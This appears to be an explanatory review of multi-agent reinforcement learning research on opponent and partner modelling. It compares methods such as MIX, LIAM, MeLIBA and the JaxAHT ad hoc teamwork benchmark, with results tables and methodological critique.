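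The researchers tuned PPO's settings on the version without a model and used them for every method. They acknowledge that tuning each method separately could change the margins. MIX takes 5.2 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 2.7 for LIAM and 1.8 for plain PPO. In predator-prey, it trained in 4.3 hours, compared with 3.4 for LIAM, 8.5 for OMG and 25.6 for MeLIBA.

### Which predictions mattered

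To compare the four targets directly, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also trained agents with only one of MIX's encoders and no gate.

| Prediction target | Other player's data needed in training? | Performance on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | yes | competitive in football, mostly poor elsewhere |
| Current observation | yes | slightly better than MIX in Kuhn poker |
| Future state | yes | strong in Kuhn poker |
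| Own future reward | no | best of the four in predator-prey and foraging, weak in Kuhn poker |

Each of the four targets did poorly in at least one game. MIX matched the best of them in predator-prey and beat all four in foraging and football. These results support the claim that the best target depends on the game, but the pattern differs somewhat from the one suggested by the example of rock-paper-scissors and chess. Kuhn poker has the shortest exchanges of the four games, yet the best target there was the opponent's observation, because it includes the hidden card. In football, the most complex game, the best target was the opponent's next action.

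The future-state encoder did well in Kuhn poker, but OMG did not, although both predict future states from local information. This weakness may therefore come from how OMG chooses and represents subgoals.

The researchers also measured how strongly each encoder influenced MIX's final embedding, using a standard method that multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it. Every encoder contributed, generally between 10% and 50% of the total. The reward encoder consistently ranked first or second in three of the four games. In Kuhn poker, the observation and future-state encoders had more influence. These percentages measure influence, not usefulness, but they broadly agree with the single-encoder results.

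Another analysis used a probe, a classifier that predicts the opponent's policy from the embedding alone. The probe identified the policy better from MIX's embeddings than from those of an untrained encoder with random parameters. This control is necessary because even an untrained recurrent network retains some information about its observations. The result shows that MIX's training adds information that distinguishes opponents.

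Being able to identify the opponent doesn't necessarily help the agent respond to it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, compared two ways of making embeddings from recorded poker games. One used a contrastive loss to tell policies apart, and the other also learned to imitate them. In Leduc poker, a simple classifier picked the right policy out of 500 58% of the time with the contrastive embeddings and 39% with the embeddings that also used imitation. But the embeddings that used imitation were better for predicting how much one policy would win against another. They reduced the prediction error by 19% compared with always guessing the average, while the contrastive embeddings reduced it by 9%.

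Replacing MIX's contrastive loss for future reward with a squared error lowered returns in predator-prey and made them less stable. In foraging, MIX did better with its gate than when it joined the four embeddings end to end or used only one of them at each step. MIX has more parameters than the methods it was compared with, but it still did better in one test that enlarged those methods and in another that shrank MIX.

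### Modelling the opponent or extra training signals

Learning to predict another player can help an agent even if its policy never receives the predictions. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent's network an extra output trained to predict the action of a fixed teammate or opponent. This training also changed the layers that the output shared with the policy. The agent earned more reward than the same network without the extra output, in a game of carrying an object together and in a small version of Bomberman. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained team members to predict one another's movements and rewards, and report an average improvement of 16%. Their agents all learned together and could send messages, so the result may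 not apply to fixed players.

The same effect might explain MIX's lead. To find out, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared four agents, each with one more component than the one before.

| Agent | Recurrent memory | Four prediction losses | Separate encoders and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | no | no | no |
| AUX-PPO | no | yes | no |
| MIX-SingleEnc | yes | yes | no |
| MIX | yes | yes | yes |

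AUX-PPO adds the predictions as extra outputs of the policy's network. MIX-SingleEnc trains one large encoder on all four predictions, with as many parameters as MIX's four encoders combined. MIX beat the other three in both foraging and football. In predator-prey with the most diverse predators, AUX-PPO and MIX-SingleEnc both did better than plain PPO, but this advantage disappeared when the prey could always see all the predators. MIX kept a clear lead in both versions. Extra training signals alone therefore don't account for MIX's results; the agent also needs a good way to use them. The researchers suggest that different predictions require conflicting changes to a shared network, which MIX avoids by keeping its encoders separate.

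They also argue that an opponent model should help even when the agent can see the whole state, because the state does not reveal which policy the opponent is using. That could explain MIX's lead in foraging and in the fully visible version of predator-prey. It is less convincing for football, where the opponents always use the same built-in AI at the same difficulty, so the agent has no hidden policy to identify. Unless the built-in players keep track of something the agent cannot see, MIX's advantage in football must come from learning more efficiently.

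The reward encoder's success raises a similar doubt. In predator-prey, it did as well alone as the full MIX, and its training target contains no data about the predators. The researchers treat the agent's future reward as a stand-in for the opponents' effect on it. But that reward also depends on the prey's own position and on nearby obstacles, so the encoder may partly be learning to estimate how good a situation is, as the critic already does.

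The comparisons also don't include a recurrent policy trained on reward alone, like RL² in the MeLIBA experiments or NAM in LIAM's. Plain PPO can't remember earlier hands in Kuhn poker or predators that have moved out of sight, so some of MIX's lead over it in those games may come from having a memory. MIX-SingleEnc has a memory, but its encoder learns from all four predictions at once. If those predictions interfere with each other, as the researchers suspect, a memory trained only on reward might do better.

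## A foraging agent that predicts its rival's destination

An opponent model's predictions can guide an agent's choices during play, or they can improve training, in which case the trained agent may no longer need them. The experiments with MIX compared agents that had trained with different components, so they could not fully separate these two effects. Petran and Edelkamp test this more directly in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (October 2026). They train an agent with a model that predicts where its rival is heading, then blank out the prediction during play and measure how much worse the agent does.

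### Two maps and three rivals

The game is a competitive form of foraging in which each piece of food goes to only one player. Two players search an 11-by-11 grid for at most 50 steps, and each piece they collect counts as one goal. The dense map has five pieces close together in the centre, while the sparse map has seven spread among walls that divide the grid into sections. The food and the players always start in the same places, so the agent mainly lacks information about where its rival is and which food is already gone.

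Both maps are symmetric, so two perfect players would each average half the food, which is 2.5 goals on the dense map and 3.5 on the sparse one. Petran and Edelkamp call this the game value and use it as a benchmark. An agent can score higher against a rival that makes mistakes.

The learner sees only the squares within a radius of 2 or 5. With the shorter radius, that is at most 25 of the 121 squares. Its rival follows one of three scripts:

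- The simple rival picks a random piece of food that it believes is still there and heads for it until the piece is gone.
- The greedy rival heads for the nearest food, but switches to another piece if it believes the learner is closer.
- The tracker sees the whole grid. It races to the food nearest the learner that it can still reach first, then waits there to keep the learner from collecting it.

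The simple and greedy rivals have the same limited sight as the learner. The learner trains only against the greedy rival, for 30,000 episodes, and then faces all three rivals without further training. During training, it therefore only has to infer where the rival is and what the rival will go for next. It doesn't have to work out which of several policies it is facing, as it would in the tests of LIAM.

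### Labels from where the rival ended up

In an earlier test by Rabinowitz and colleagues, a trained network called ToMnet predicted which of four objects an agent would take on a grid of the same size. If the agent had once gone out of its way to reach a distant object, ToMnet confidently predicted that it would choose that object again. The prediction was less confident if the agent had taken the closest object, because the agent might simply prefer whatever was nearby.

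A small experiment by Yu and colleagues, who developed OMG, suggests that knowing an opponent's destination can speed up training. Two players on an 11-by-11 grid raced for two rewards, and the opponent always headed for one of them. The researchers gave a Q-learning agent either the opponent's true next action or its true destination. The agent learned faster with the destination because its table of Q-values had fewer entries to fill in. After 10 million steps, though, both versions had learned equally useful Q-values.

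The agent built by Petran and Edelkamp has to infer the destination. A transformer reads up to 50 steps of the learner's observations and produces a heatmap $\hat{G}_t$, which gives each square a probability of being the rival's next destination. A deep Q-network receives the heatmap as an extra layer on top of its view of the grid. It learns by moving its estimate $Q(o_t, a_t, \hat{G}_t)$ towards

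$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q'\big(o_{t+1}, a^{*}, \hat{G}_{t+1}\big), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_a Q\big(o_{t+1}, a, \hat{G}_{t+1}\big),$$

where $Q'$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The baseline is the same Q-network without the heatmap.

The transformer learns from labels that the training program assigns after each episode. The program uses the rival's rewards to find when it collected food and the true states to find where. If the rival collected one piece at step 9 and another at step 20, for example, the first location labels the steps up to 9 and the second labels the steps from there to 20. The program spreads each label over nearby squares, so that predicting a square near the right one gives a lower loss than predicting a distant one, and narrows the spread as training goes on. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the heatmap.

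The program uses privileged information, namely the true states and the rival's rewards, only to make the labels. During play, the transformer needs only the learner's own observations. The labels are more concrete than OMG's subgoals, which depend on the learner's own value estimates. But they record where the rival ended up, which is not always where it was heading at the time. A greedy rival may walk towards one piece for several steps, lose it to the learner and collect another, and the program then labels all of those steps with the second piece.

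Petran and Edelkamp pretrain the transformer on games between scripted players so that the Q-network gets meaningful predictions from its first episode. Without pretraining, the early heatmaps would be little more than noise, and the Q-network could learn to ignore them. To address the same problem in OMG, Yu and colleagues at first gave the Q-network mostly subgoals chosen with hindsight from the recorded game, then gradually replaced them with inferred subgoals. In their foraging game, this worked better than using either kind of subgoal throughout.

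The transformer's pretraining games included the simple rival, but the Q-network was not trained against it. The results against this rival therefore show how well the learned policy transfers, but not whether the transformer can predict an unfamiliar player.

### Failed training runs

Q-learning is prone to instability because it learns partly from its own estimates (bootstrapping). The target $y_t$ combines one actual reward with an estimate of everything that follows. Petran and Edelkamp also train agents with three-step returns, which add up three actual rewards before using an estimate. If the agent is nine steps from some food, the value of that food has to pass back through nine updates with one-step returns, but only three with three-step returns.

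van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, measured the effect of this choice in 57 Atari games. They trained deep Q-networks in 336 configurations per game and counted the runs in which a value estimate rose above 100, the highest return possible. Longer returns made this less common. The version that took its targets directly from the network it was updating did worst, with unrealistic values in 61% of runs. Both agents in the foraging study use the more stable design, with a separate copy of the network, but some of their one-step runs still failed.

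Only the baseline failed seriously, in three of the four combinations of map and sight radius. On the sparse map with short sight, one of its three one-step runs collapsed. With long sight on the same map, all three finished between 1.3 and 1.6 goals, or 37% to 46% of the game value. On the dense map with short sight, all three finished between 47% and 68% of the game value. The agent with the heatmap never collapsed, and none of its runs on the dense map finished below 80% of the game value. Its results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.31 goals in the sparse-map tests, compared with 0.50 to 0.79 for the baseline.

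Three-step returns made the baseline much more reliable, but the agent with the heatmap still did better on the sparse map. Against the greedy rival, it reached 95% of the game value with short sight and 99.9% with long sight, while the baseline reached 77% and 88%.

The heatmap may steady training by making rewards easier to predict. Suppose the rival reaches a piece of food first half the time. The same observation then leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the reward's variance is 0.25. If a heatmap correctly predicts who will arrive first 90% of the time, the variance given that prediction falls to 0.09. The study did not test this explanation. Petran and Edelkamp credit the model as a whole, and say they cannot tell whether the benefit comes from predicting destinations or just from an extra input that summarises the past.

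### Why the tracker is hardly worth predicting

After training, each agent played 1,000 episodes per run against each rival. The table shows how many more goals the agent with the heatmap scored than the baseline did on the sparse map, with the standard deviation across training runs.

| Rival | Sight radius | Lead with three-step returns | Lead with one-step returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | 0.64 ± 0.20 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |
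| Greedy | 5 | 0.41 ± 0.07 | 1.50 ± 0.26 |
| Simple | 2 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.66 ± 0.05 |
| Simple | 5 | 0.52 ± 0.10 | 1.16 ± 0.05 |
| Tracker | 2 | 0.12 ± 0.39 | 0.52 ± 0.13 |
| Tracker | 5 | 0.02 ± 0.09 | 1.13 ± 0.27 |

With three-step returns, the heatmap helped against both foragers but made almost no difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that a forager heads for a particular piece of food, which the learner often cannot see but can infer from how the forager has moved, whereas the tracker's destination depends mostly on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows.

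On the sparse map, the tracker also gives up roughly 2.2 goals of its own to get in the learner's way, and the learner loses about one. Together they collect about 3.5 goals, compared with about seven when the learner plays against a forager.

Neither agent had trained against the tracker, so the result does not rule out that a model of the tracker could be useful. An agent that had trained against it might learn to lure it to one piece of food and then run for another, and would need to know where the tracker was to time the move.

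These averages come from only three training runs per setting, or two in the one-step rows with short sight. Those rows have fewer because Petran and Edelkamp left out a baseline run that collapsed and the run paired with it. Leaving out this pair probably makes the average lead look smaller, but it also hides much of the variation between runs. Three of the leads with three-step returns are no larger than their standard deviations: the 0.31 against the simple rival with short sight, and both leads against the tracker.

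### Blanking the heatmap

Petran and Edelkamp tested whether the trained agent still needed its predictions by setting every number in the heatmap to zero during play and changing nothing else. The first two columns of results show the agent's own score with three-step returns. The last two show its remaining lead over the baseline with the heatmap blank, again on the sparse map.

| Rival | Sight radius | Goals with heatmap | Goals with blank heatmap | Remaining lead, three-step | Remaining lead, one-step |
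|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | 3.33 | 2.23 | −0.47 | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 5 | 3.50 | 3.02 | −0.07 | 0.84 |
| Simple | 2 | 2.77 | 2.10 | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Simple | 5 | 2.81 | 2.57 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | 2.09 | 1.71 | −0.26 | 0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 | 2.29 | 2.17 | −0.10 | 0.87 |

With three-step returns, where the baseline also trained well, blanking the agent's predictions eliminated its lead in five of the six cases. Against the greedy rival with short sight, a lead of 0.64 goals became a deficit of 0.47. The agent depended on its predictions during play. With one-step returns, the agent still led the baseline against every rival after blanking, and blanking did not reduce its lead against the tracker with short sight. Most of the benefit with one-step returns came from better training.

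The agent relied on the heatmap more when it could see less. With three-step returns, blanking the heatmap reduced the agent's goals against the greedy rival by 1.10 when the agent had short sight and by 0.48 when it had long sight. The reduction was also smaller with long sight against the other two rivals. Even against the tracker, the agent lost almost 0.4 goals with short sight. The tracker goes only for food that it can reach first, so its plans also depend on its own position, which an agent with short sight often can't see.

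With one-step returns, however, the heatmap agent's overall lead over the baseline against the greedy rival grew from 0.71 to 1.50 goals as visibility improved. The heatmap agent made good use of the extra information, but the baseline's training was so unstable that it scored less than it had with poorer visibility.

An all-zero heatmap is also an unfamiliar input, since the Q-network had only received maps with some probability on them. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that the drop therefore combines the loss of information with the effect of a strange input. With a blank heatmap, the agent has the same information as the baseline, so losing the information cannot by itself explain why it does worse than the baseline. Either the zeros disrupted the network or it had never learned to play without a prediction. The drop of 1.10 goals therefore probably overestimates how much the prediction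 helps, and the lead of 0.64 is a better guide. A heatmap from a different episode would have been a fairer substitute, because it would look normal but contain little information about the current game.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues built two agents that learned a prediction task. One simply had an extra output for the prediction. The other also fed the features behind its prediction into its choice of action and its value estimates, much as DPIQN does. Both learned more steadily than an agent without the prediction task. The agent with only an extra output could benefit because its prediction and its policy shared layers. The foraging agent's transformer and Q-network are separate, so the heatmap can affect the Q-network's training only as an input.

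### Plentiful food and a better-informed baseline

On the dense map, the model made much less difference. The table shows the share of the game value that each agent reached against the greedy rival.

| Sight radius | Returns | Baseline | With heatmap | Lead in goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one-step | 55% | 82% | 0.68 |
| 2 | three-step | 91% | 100% | 0.23 |
| 5 | one-step | 96% | 105% | 0.23 |
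| 5 | three-step | 100% | 102% | 0.04 |

An agent that loses a race for one piece of food can usually find another nearby, so it gains little by knowing where its rival is heading. Wherever the baseline trained successfully, it was already close to the game value, and the heatmap could add at most 0.23 goals. The agent led the baseline by a large margin only with short sight and one-step returns. Blanking the heatmap there lowered its score by no more than 0.05 goals against any rival, so almost all of the benefit came from training.

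Petran and Edelkamp attribute the difference between the maps to food density. This is plausible, but the sparse map also has dividing walls and two more pieces of food, and two maps are too few to separate these effects.

A larger concern is that the baseline received only the current observation, while the heatmap summarised up to 50 steps of history. The researchers partly addressed this by giving both agents an additional map of estimated positions, called a belief map. Against the greedy rival on the sparse map, this reduced the heatmap agent's lead over the baseline from 0.90 goals to 0.60 with short sight and from 0.96 to 0.04 with long sight, averaged over one-step and three-step returns. The baseline's improvement from 68% to 84% of the game value accounts for about three fifths of the long-sight change. The rest came from the heatmap agent, which did worse when it also had the belief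 map.

Some of the model's apparent benefit therefore came from comparing it with a baseline that lacked information, as Petran and Edelkamp conclude. When the agent can see only a short distance, predicting the rival's destination still seems to provide a benefit that estimated positions do not. But the study does not compare the model with a recurrent Q-network trained on reward alone, which could have used the same history as the transformer, or with earlier opponent models. The researchers say that those earlier models assume different kinds of observations, though LIAM, at least, needs only local information during play.

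### When a teammate's goal is hard to see

In all these tests, the value of a prediction depended on how much the agent could already observe. GRILL, a method from March 2026, let its developers directly vary how much the agent could observe. It is designed for an agent whose teammate may not share its goals. Some goals require both players, so the agent should pursue them only if its teammate shares them. Otherwise it does better working alone.

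GRILL's upper level learns which goal to pursue by reinforcement learning, and its lower level learns how to reach that goal by imitation. The agent can see the whole game and a list of numbers describing its teammate's goals, with random noise added. A second version, GRILL-M, also has an encoder that learns to predict the teammate's actions, much like LIAM's, and passes the resulting embedding to the policy.

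With the usual small noise variance of 0.05, GRILL-M earned only 5.5% more than GRILL in foraging. Its lead grew steadily as the developers increased the noise, reaching 95.2% at a variance of 1, and 142.6% when they removed the description of the teammate's goals altogether. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs, so it is less likely to be due to chance than the results from three runs. In the other test game, where the players had to meet on certain squares, the two versions did equally well. The developers think a teammate's movements reveal its goal more clearly there, so the agent may not need a separate model to recognise it.

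The percentages may exaggerate the trend because they express the difference between GRILL-M and GRILL relative to GRILL's reward. If GRILL earns less as the noise increases, the same difference in reward becomes a larger percentage. GRILL-M's encoder is also recurrent, whereas GRILL's policies seem to have no memory. An agent that cannot see its teammate's goal has to infer it from the teammate's past actions, so even an ordinary memory trained on reward might have recovered much of what GRILL lost.

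## Explicit models compared with ordinary memory in cooperative games

An agent that remembers what its partner has done may not need a separate model of that partner. The papers on DRON, MIX and the destination-predicting forager did not compare their systems with a recurrent policy trained on reward alone, so their results do not show how much an ordinary memory would have achieved. Two studies of cooperative games address this question more directly. One examined what such a memory learns about a partner without being trained to model it, and the other compared it with LIAM and MeLIBA under equal conditions.

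### Working with strangers

Both studies concern ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with teammates it did not train with and knows nothing about. The teammates are competent, all the agents receive the same reward, and they cannot agree on anything beforehand. *JaxAHT* credits Peter Stone and colleagues with formalising the problem in 2010 and gives the example of an assistant working with people it has never met. Agents that train together often settle on arbitrary conventions, such as the colour codes in double speaker-listener, and these do not work with a partner that has learned different ones.

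Researchers train the controlled agent with one set of fixed teammates and test it with another set, $\mathcal{T}$. Its score is the average return over the test set,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\pi_{-i} \in \mathcal{T}} J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $J$ is the expected return of the team. LIAM's original objective averaged over the policies used in training. Here an agent gets no credit for doing well with its training partners unless what it has learned also works with new ones.

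### Learning how fast a partner works

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) trained recurrent agents with PPO to play the cooking game Overcooked. The agents had no prediction task and no separate encoder. They earned reward for delivering soup and, early in training, for intermediate steps such as putting onions in the pot.

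Each partner could prepare ingredients or serve soup, and partners differed in how long they had to wait between actions at each job. In training, the waiting times were chosen separately for the two jobs from {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9}. In testing, they came from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10}. The agent always had a waiting time of 2. Unusually, it also decided at every step which job its partner should do.

In five small kitchens, the agents trained with varied partners did better than both agents without memory and recurrent agents trained with a single partner. They also tended to give each partner the job it was faster at. However, all the partners used the same two networks, one for each job, so new partners differed only in speed. The test does not show how the agents would cope with a partner that worked in a different way. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained each type of agent five times per kitchen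 and tested only the best of the five, so the results show what memory can achieve in a good run rather than a typical one.

The researchers tested what the agents remembered by training linear probes (simple classifiers) to predict a partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, these probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent spent time with its partner. Accuracy was highest for agents that had trained with varied partners.

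In another experiment, the partner's speeds changed once, at an unpredictable time, in half of the 600-step training episodes. In testing, the partner always began fast at preparing and slow at serving, then switched to the reverse at step 300. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing to mostly serving. The agent's memory also came to resemble that of agents whose partners had the second set of speeds from the start. The agent adapted without resetting its memory or changing its network, but it had been trained on such changes.

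### Agents that cannot see their partner

In a third experiment, the agent observed only its own position, the direction it was facing and what it was holding. Its partner's role was always to prepare ingredients, but the partner took random actions some of the time. The six test partners acted at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time, so they were either very good or nearly useless.

| Blind agent | Soups per episode |
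|---|---|
| Recurrent, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Recurrent, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Without memory | 1.08 |

We can learn little about partners from the very low score without memory, because a blind cook that cannot remember what it has just done will struggle to make soup with anyone. The 3.6-soup gap between the two recurrent agents is more informative, since both had a memory. It shows that training with varied partners helps. The agent may have learned to recognise a poor partner and do more of the work itself, or it may have learned a single routine that works fairly well with both good and bad partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues favour the first explanation, but the average score is consistent with both.

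### Why the agent's influence matters

The probes recovered much less about partners when the agent could not choose their jobs. Its memory contained even less about their speeds than the memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that information about partners forms when the agent has a use for it.

Suppose each soup takes ten actions to prepare and ten to serve, and the agent can act every three steps. Its partner can prepare every two steps but serve only every ten. If the agent serves and its partner prepares, serving is the slower job, and the team makes a soup every 30 steps. If they swap, the partner needs 100 steps to serve each soup. With a partner who has the opposite strengths, the agent should prepare instead, so remembering which partner it has can more than triple the team's output.

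Now suppose that the agent cannot choose who does which task, and its partner is preparing the soup. The agent should serve, even if the partner would have been faster at serving. It can see from the pot whether the soup is ready, so remembering how quickly the partner fills the pot is of little use. Training on reward does not reinforce storing information that would not change the agent's actions.

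The agent's own speed had a similar effect. A faster agent learned a policy that did not depend on its partner, while a slower one had trouble learning an effective policy at all. The researchers chose a waiting time of 2 to avoid both problems, so they tested the partner models in a game adjusted to make those models useful.

Such information can be useful even when the learner cannot influence its partner. In the matching game, the learner cannot change what its partner does, but it still needs to know whether that partner is an A-type or a B-type. The blind agents could not assign their partner a job either, because it only ever prepared ingredients.

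The comparison also has two weaknesses. First, the partner of the agent without influence changed jobs halfway through the episode, so nothing in the first half could reveal its speed at the second job, whereas an agent that assigns the jobs can try both early. Second, the assigning agent's memory must also contain its next assignment, because the policy chooses actions from that memory, and a probe could partly infer the partner's speeds from this choice. Altering the memory and checking whether the agent then treats its partner differently would be a more direct test. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a similar one, starting an episode with the memory from an earlier episode with the same partner and measuring whether the agent adapts faster.

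### The same tuning for every method

These experiments show that reward alone can produce a partner model, but not whether a purpose-built model would have been better. *JaxAHT* made that comparison by testing PPO, LIAM and MeLIBA in five cooperative tasks. All three agents used S5, a type of recurrent network that processes long histories efficiently, so PPO had a memory trained only on reward, unlike the plain PPO in the tests of MIX.

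Two of the five tasks involved foraging on grids of 7 by 7 and 12 by 12 squares. Two were set in Overcooked kitchens, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. The fifth was Mini Hanabi, a version of the card game Hanabi with three colours and three ranks instead of five of each. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints to help each other play cards in the right order.

The researchers first tuned each method separately for each task. They tried 140 combinations of settings, or every combination if there were fewer, and kept the one with the highest average return when paired with validation teammates, which differed from both the training and test teammates. Each method then trained for 30 million steps, or 60 million in Coordination Ring, with five random seeds.

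Tuning on this scale used to be too slow for most university groups. *JaxAHT* trained 300 copies of LIAM on one graphics processor, for 3 million steps each, in 126 minutes. The researchers estimate that the older software would have needed more than 202 hours. The tuning was worthwhile because different settings of the same method produced a wide range of returns.

The final training used two populations of teammates. Fictitious co-play (FCP) trains several teams separately and saves copies of their members at different stages, which gives a mixture of skill levels. CoMeDi trains teammates one after another and rewards each new one for playing well with copies of itself but badly with the earlier ones. That could teach a teammate to sabotage any partner it doesn't recognise, so CoMeDi also trains it to keep cooperating when it starts from situations that arise when two conventions mix.

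The test teammates included hand-written programs, agents trained by reinforcement learning and, except in Hanabi, policies based on records of human play. The table compares the two modelling methods with recurrent PPO.

| Task | LIAM | MeLIBA |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 by 7 | about the same | about the same |
| Foraging, 12 by 12 | about the same | about the same |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | better | much better |
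| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | no clear gain | much better |
| Mini Hanabi | much worse | much worse |

In foraging, the small differences that appeared favoured PPO. In Overcooked, *JaxAHT* reports that MeLIBA beat both other methods with either training population, although it states in the results caption that modelling helped only with the more diverse CoMeDi population. An advantage that grows with diversity would match the results of the MIX tests.

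The result in Mini Hanabi is surprising because LIAM normally learns to predict what its partner observes, which in Hanabi includes the agent's own hidden cards. LIAM did well in double speaker-listener, which has the same structure but with a hidden colour in place of the cards.

The tuning was careful but may not have been equally thorough for all three methods. LIAM and MeLIBA have settings that PPO lacks, so 140 attempts cover less of their range. The researchers also tuned all three methods with FCP teammates, using only a quarter of the final training time. This favours settings that lead to fast learning with those teammates, and such settings may not be the best for a longer run with CoMeDi teammates.

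### Two explanations that remain untested

*JaxAHT* attributes the gains in Overcooked to roles. If one cook fetches onions, the other should deliver dishes, so the best response changes sharply from one teammate to another. The researchers suggest that a policy has difficulty representing such different responses unless it receives a description of its teammate. They argue that a policy with ordinary memory can learn whatever it needs in foraging and Hanabi, and they cite Mon-Williams and colleagues in support.

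That evidence seems to conflict with *JaxAHT*, which found that memory was not enough in Overcooked. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that agents with memory learn about their partners in the same game, in kitchens that included versions of Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. The two results are compatible if partners who differ in two speeds are easier to learn about than partners who differ in their roles. An agent's memory can also contain useful information about a partner and still work less well than a dedicated model.

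Measurements in *JaxAHT* also complicate the explanation. The researchers trained a separate partner for each test teammate, then tested every partner with every teammate. In all three games, teammates generally did best with the partner trained for them, so most needed their own response. If different best responses were all that mattered, modelling should have helped in foraging and Hanabi too. The responses may differ more in Overcooked, or the teammate may be harder to identify there, but the study does not measure how much either contributes.

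The second explanation is that learning to predict the teammate interferes with learning to earn reward. This can happen when the same parameters serve both purposes. Write $g_R$ for the gradient of the reward loss and $g_M$ for the gradient of the modelling loss, which has weight $\lambda$. A small training step of size $\mu$ then changes the reward loss by about

$$-\mu\left(\lVert g_R\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_R \cdot g_M\right).$$

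The prediction task speeds up learning when its gradient points in a similar direction to the reward loss gradient, and slows or reverses it when the two conflict. For example, if the reward loss gradient is $g_R = (1, 0)$ and the prediction loss gradient is $g_M = (-2, 1)$, giving the prediction loss a weight of 0.25 halves the improvement in the reward loss. A weight of 1 makes the reward loss rise by as much as it would have fallen without the prediction task.

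In the original LIAM, however, the gradients cannot conflict, because each loss updates only its own network. Modelling could still harm the policy, because the policy has to learn from an embedding whose meaning keeps changing while the encoder trains. Petran and Edelkamp pretrained their transformer to avoid a similar problem.

*JaxAHT* tested neither explanation. To test the role explanation, researchers could give PPO the teammate's role directly and see whether MeLIBA's lead disappears. To test the interference explanation, they could vary the weight of the modelling loss or measure whether the two gradients conflict.

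A prediction task can harm performance. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) compared agents trained by independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately, with agents that also had to predict the other players' future positions and belongings. The extra task didn't help, and in almost all cases the agents did worse. Training them to predict their own surroundings as well hurt performance significantly. All the players were learning from scratch, so their behaviour kept changing, which makes prediction harder than it is with fixed teammates.

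### Why LIAM had gained in foraging before

In 2021, LIAM clearly beat NAM in foraging, where NAM was a recurrent policy without an agent model. *JaxAHT* found no such lead, but its test differed in almost every way.

| | Original LIAM test | *JaxAHT* |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 20 by 20 | 7 by 7 and 12 by 12 |
| Controlled agent's view | four squares in each direction | whole grid in the 7-by-7 task |
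| Reward | the agent's own share of the food | shared by the team |
| Test partners | the ten policies used in training | policies not used in training |
| Learning algorithm | A2C | PPO |
| Training steps | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tuning | mostly in double speaker-listener | separately for each method and task |

Visibility is probably an important part of the answer. In the original experiments, the agent saw only a small part of the grid, so predicting its partner's full view trained LIAM to keep track of what was out of sight. The code page for *JaxAHT* describes the 7-by-7 game as fully observable, so the partner's view adds little to what the agent already sees. LIAM also performed poorly in the tests of MIX when the foraging agent could see the whole grid.

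The stronger baseline may also matter. NAM might have gained from further tuning, since the one setting that Papoudakis and colleagues adjusted for foraging, the weight on exploration, significantly improved every method. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, showed how much such choices can matter for recurrent agents. They ran a carefully designed recurrent agent in 21 environments from studies of six specialised methods. It learned faster and reached higher returns than the specialised methods in 18 of them.

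*JaxAHT* found a similar result among methods for generating training teammates. FCP was one of the three strongest overall, although researchers had developed several of the newer methods to overcome its limitations. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons controlled training budgets less strictly.

The longer training could also have reduced LIAM's advantage, since three times as many steps give a memory trained on reward more time to learn which information to keep.

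The effect of the unfamiliar partners is less clear. An encoder may misrepresent a partner unlike any it has trained with, which would put LIAM at a disadvantage. But LIOM, LIAM's forerunner, still outperformed a policy without a model when the partners were new. Separating these causes would require changing one at a time, for example by running *JaxAHT*'s tuned agents on the 12-by-12 grid with different sight distances.

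### When the best response is not the best

A team's return depends on both players, so a low return may be due to a weak teammate. *JaxAHT* therefore divides each return by an estimate of what a best response would earn with the same teammate. If that estimate is 80, an agent that earns 60 scores 0.75.

Computing an exact best response is rarely practical in games of this size. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains the usual substitute, which is to use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to search for a best response to the fixed policy. The algorithm may find only an approximation, so the learned policy's return is a lower bound on the return of the true best response.

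*JaxAHT* trained a PPO agent for 10 million steps with each test teammate alone. It then paired every agent with every teammate and used the highest return with each teammate as that teammate's ceiling. For some of the hand-written foragers, the researchers programmed an optimal partner instead of estimating the ceiling. Agents from the main benchmark sometimes beat the estimated ceilings, occasionally by a lot, even though they had never trained with the test teammates and the agents that set the ceilings had each specialised in one.

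The researchers think that varied training taught the benchmark agents general skills, and that learning from scratch with a single teammate can be hard. One of the hand-written foragers could cause this difficulty, because it picks two squares next to a piece of food and waits until its partner is standing on one of them before it approaches. A beginner moving at random will seldom stand in the right place long enough to earn anything, but an agent that has already learned to wait beside food may succeed quickly. The benchmark agents also trained for three to six times as many steps, so part of their advantage may come from extra practice.

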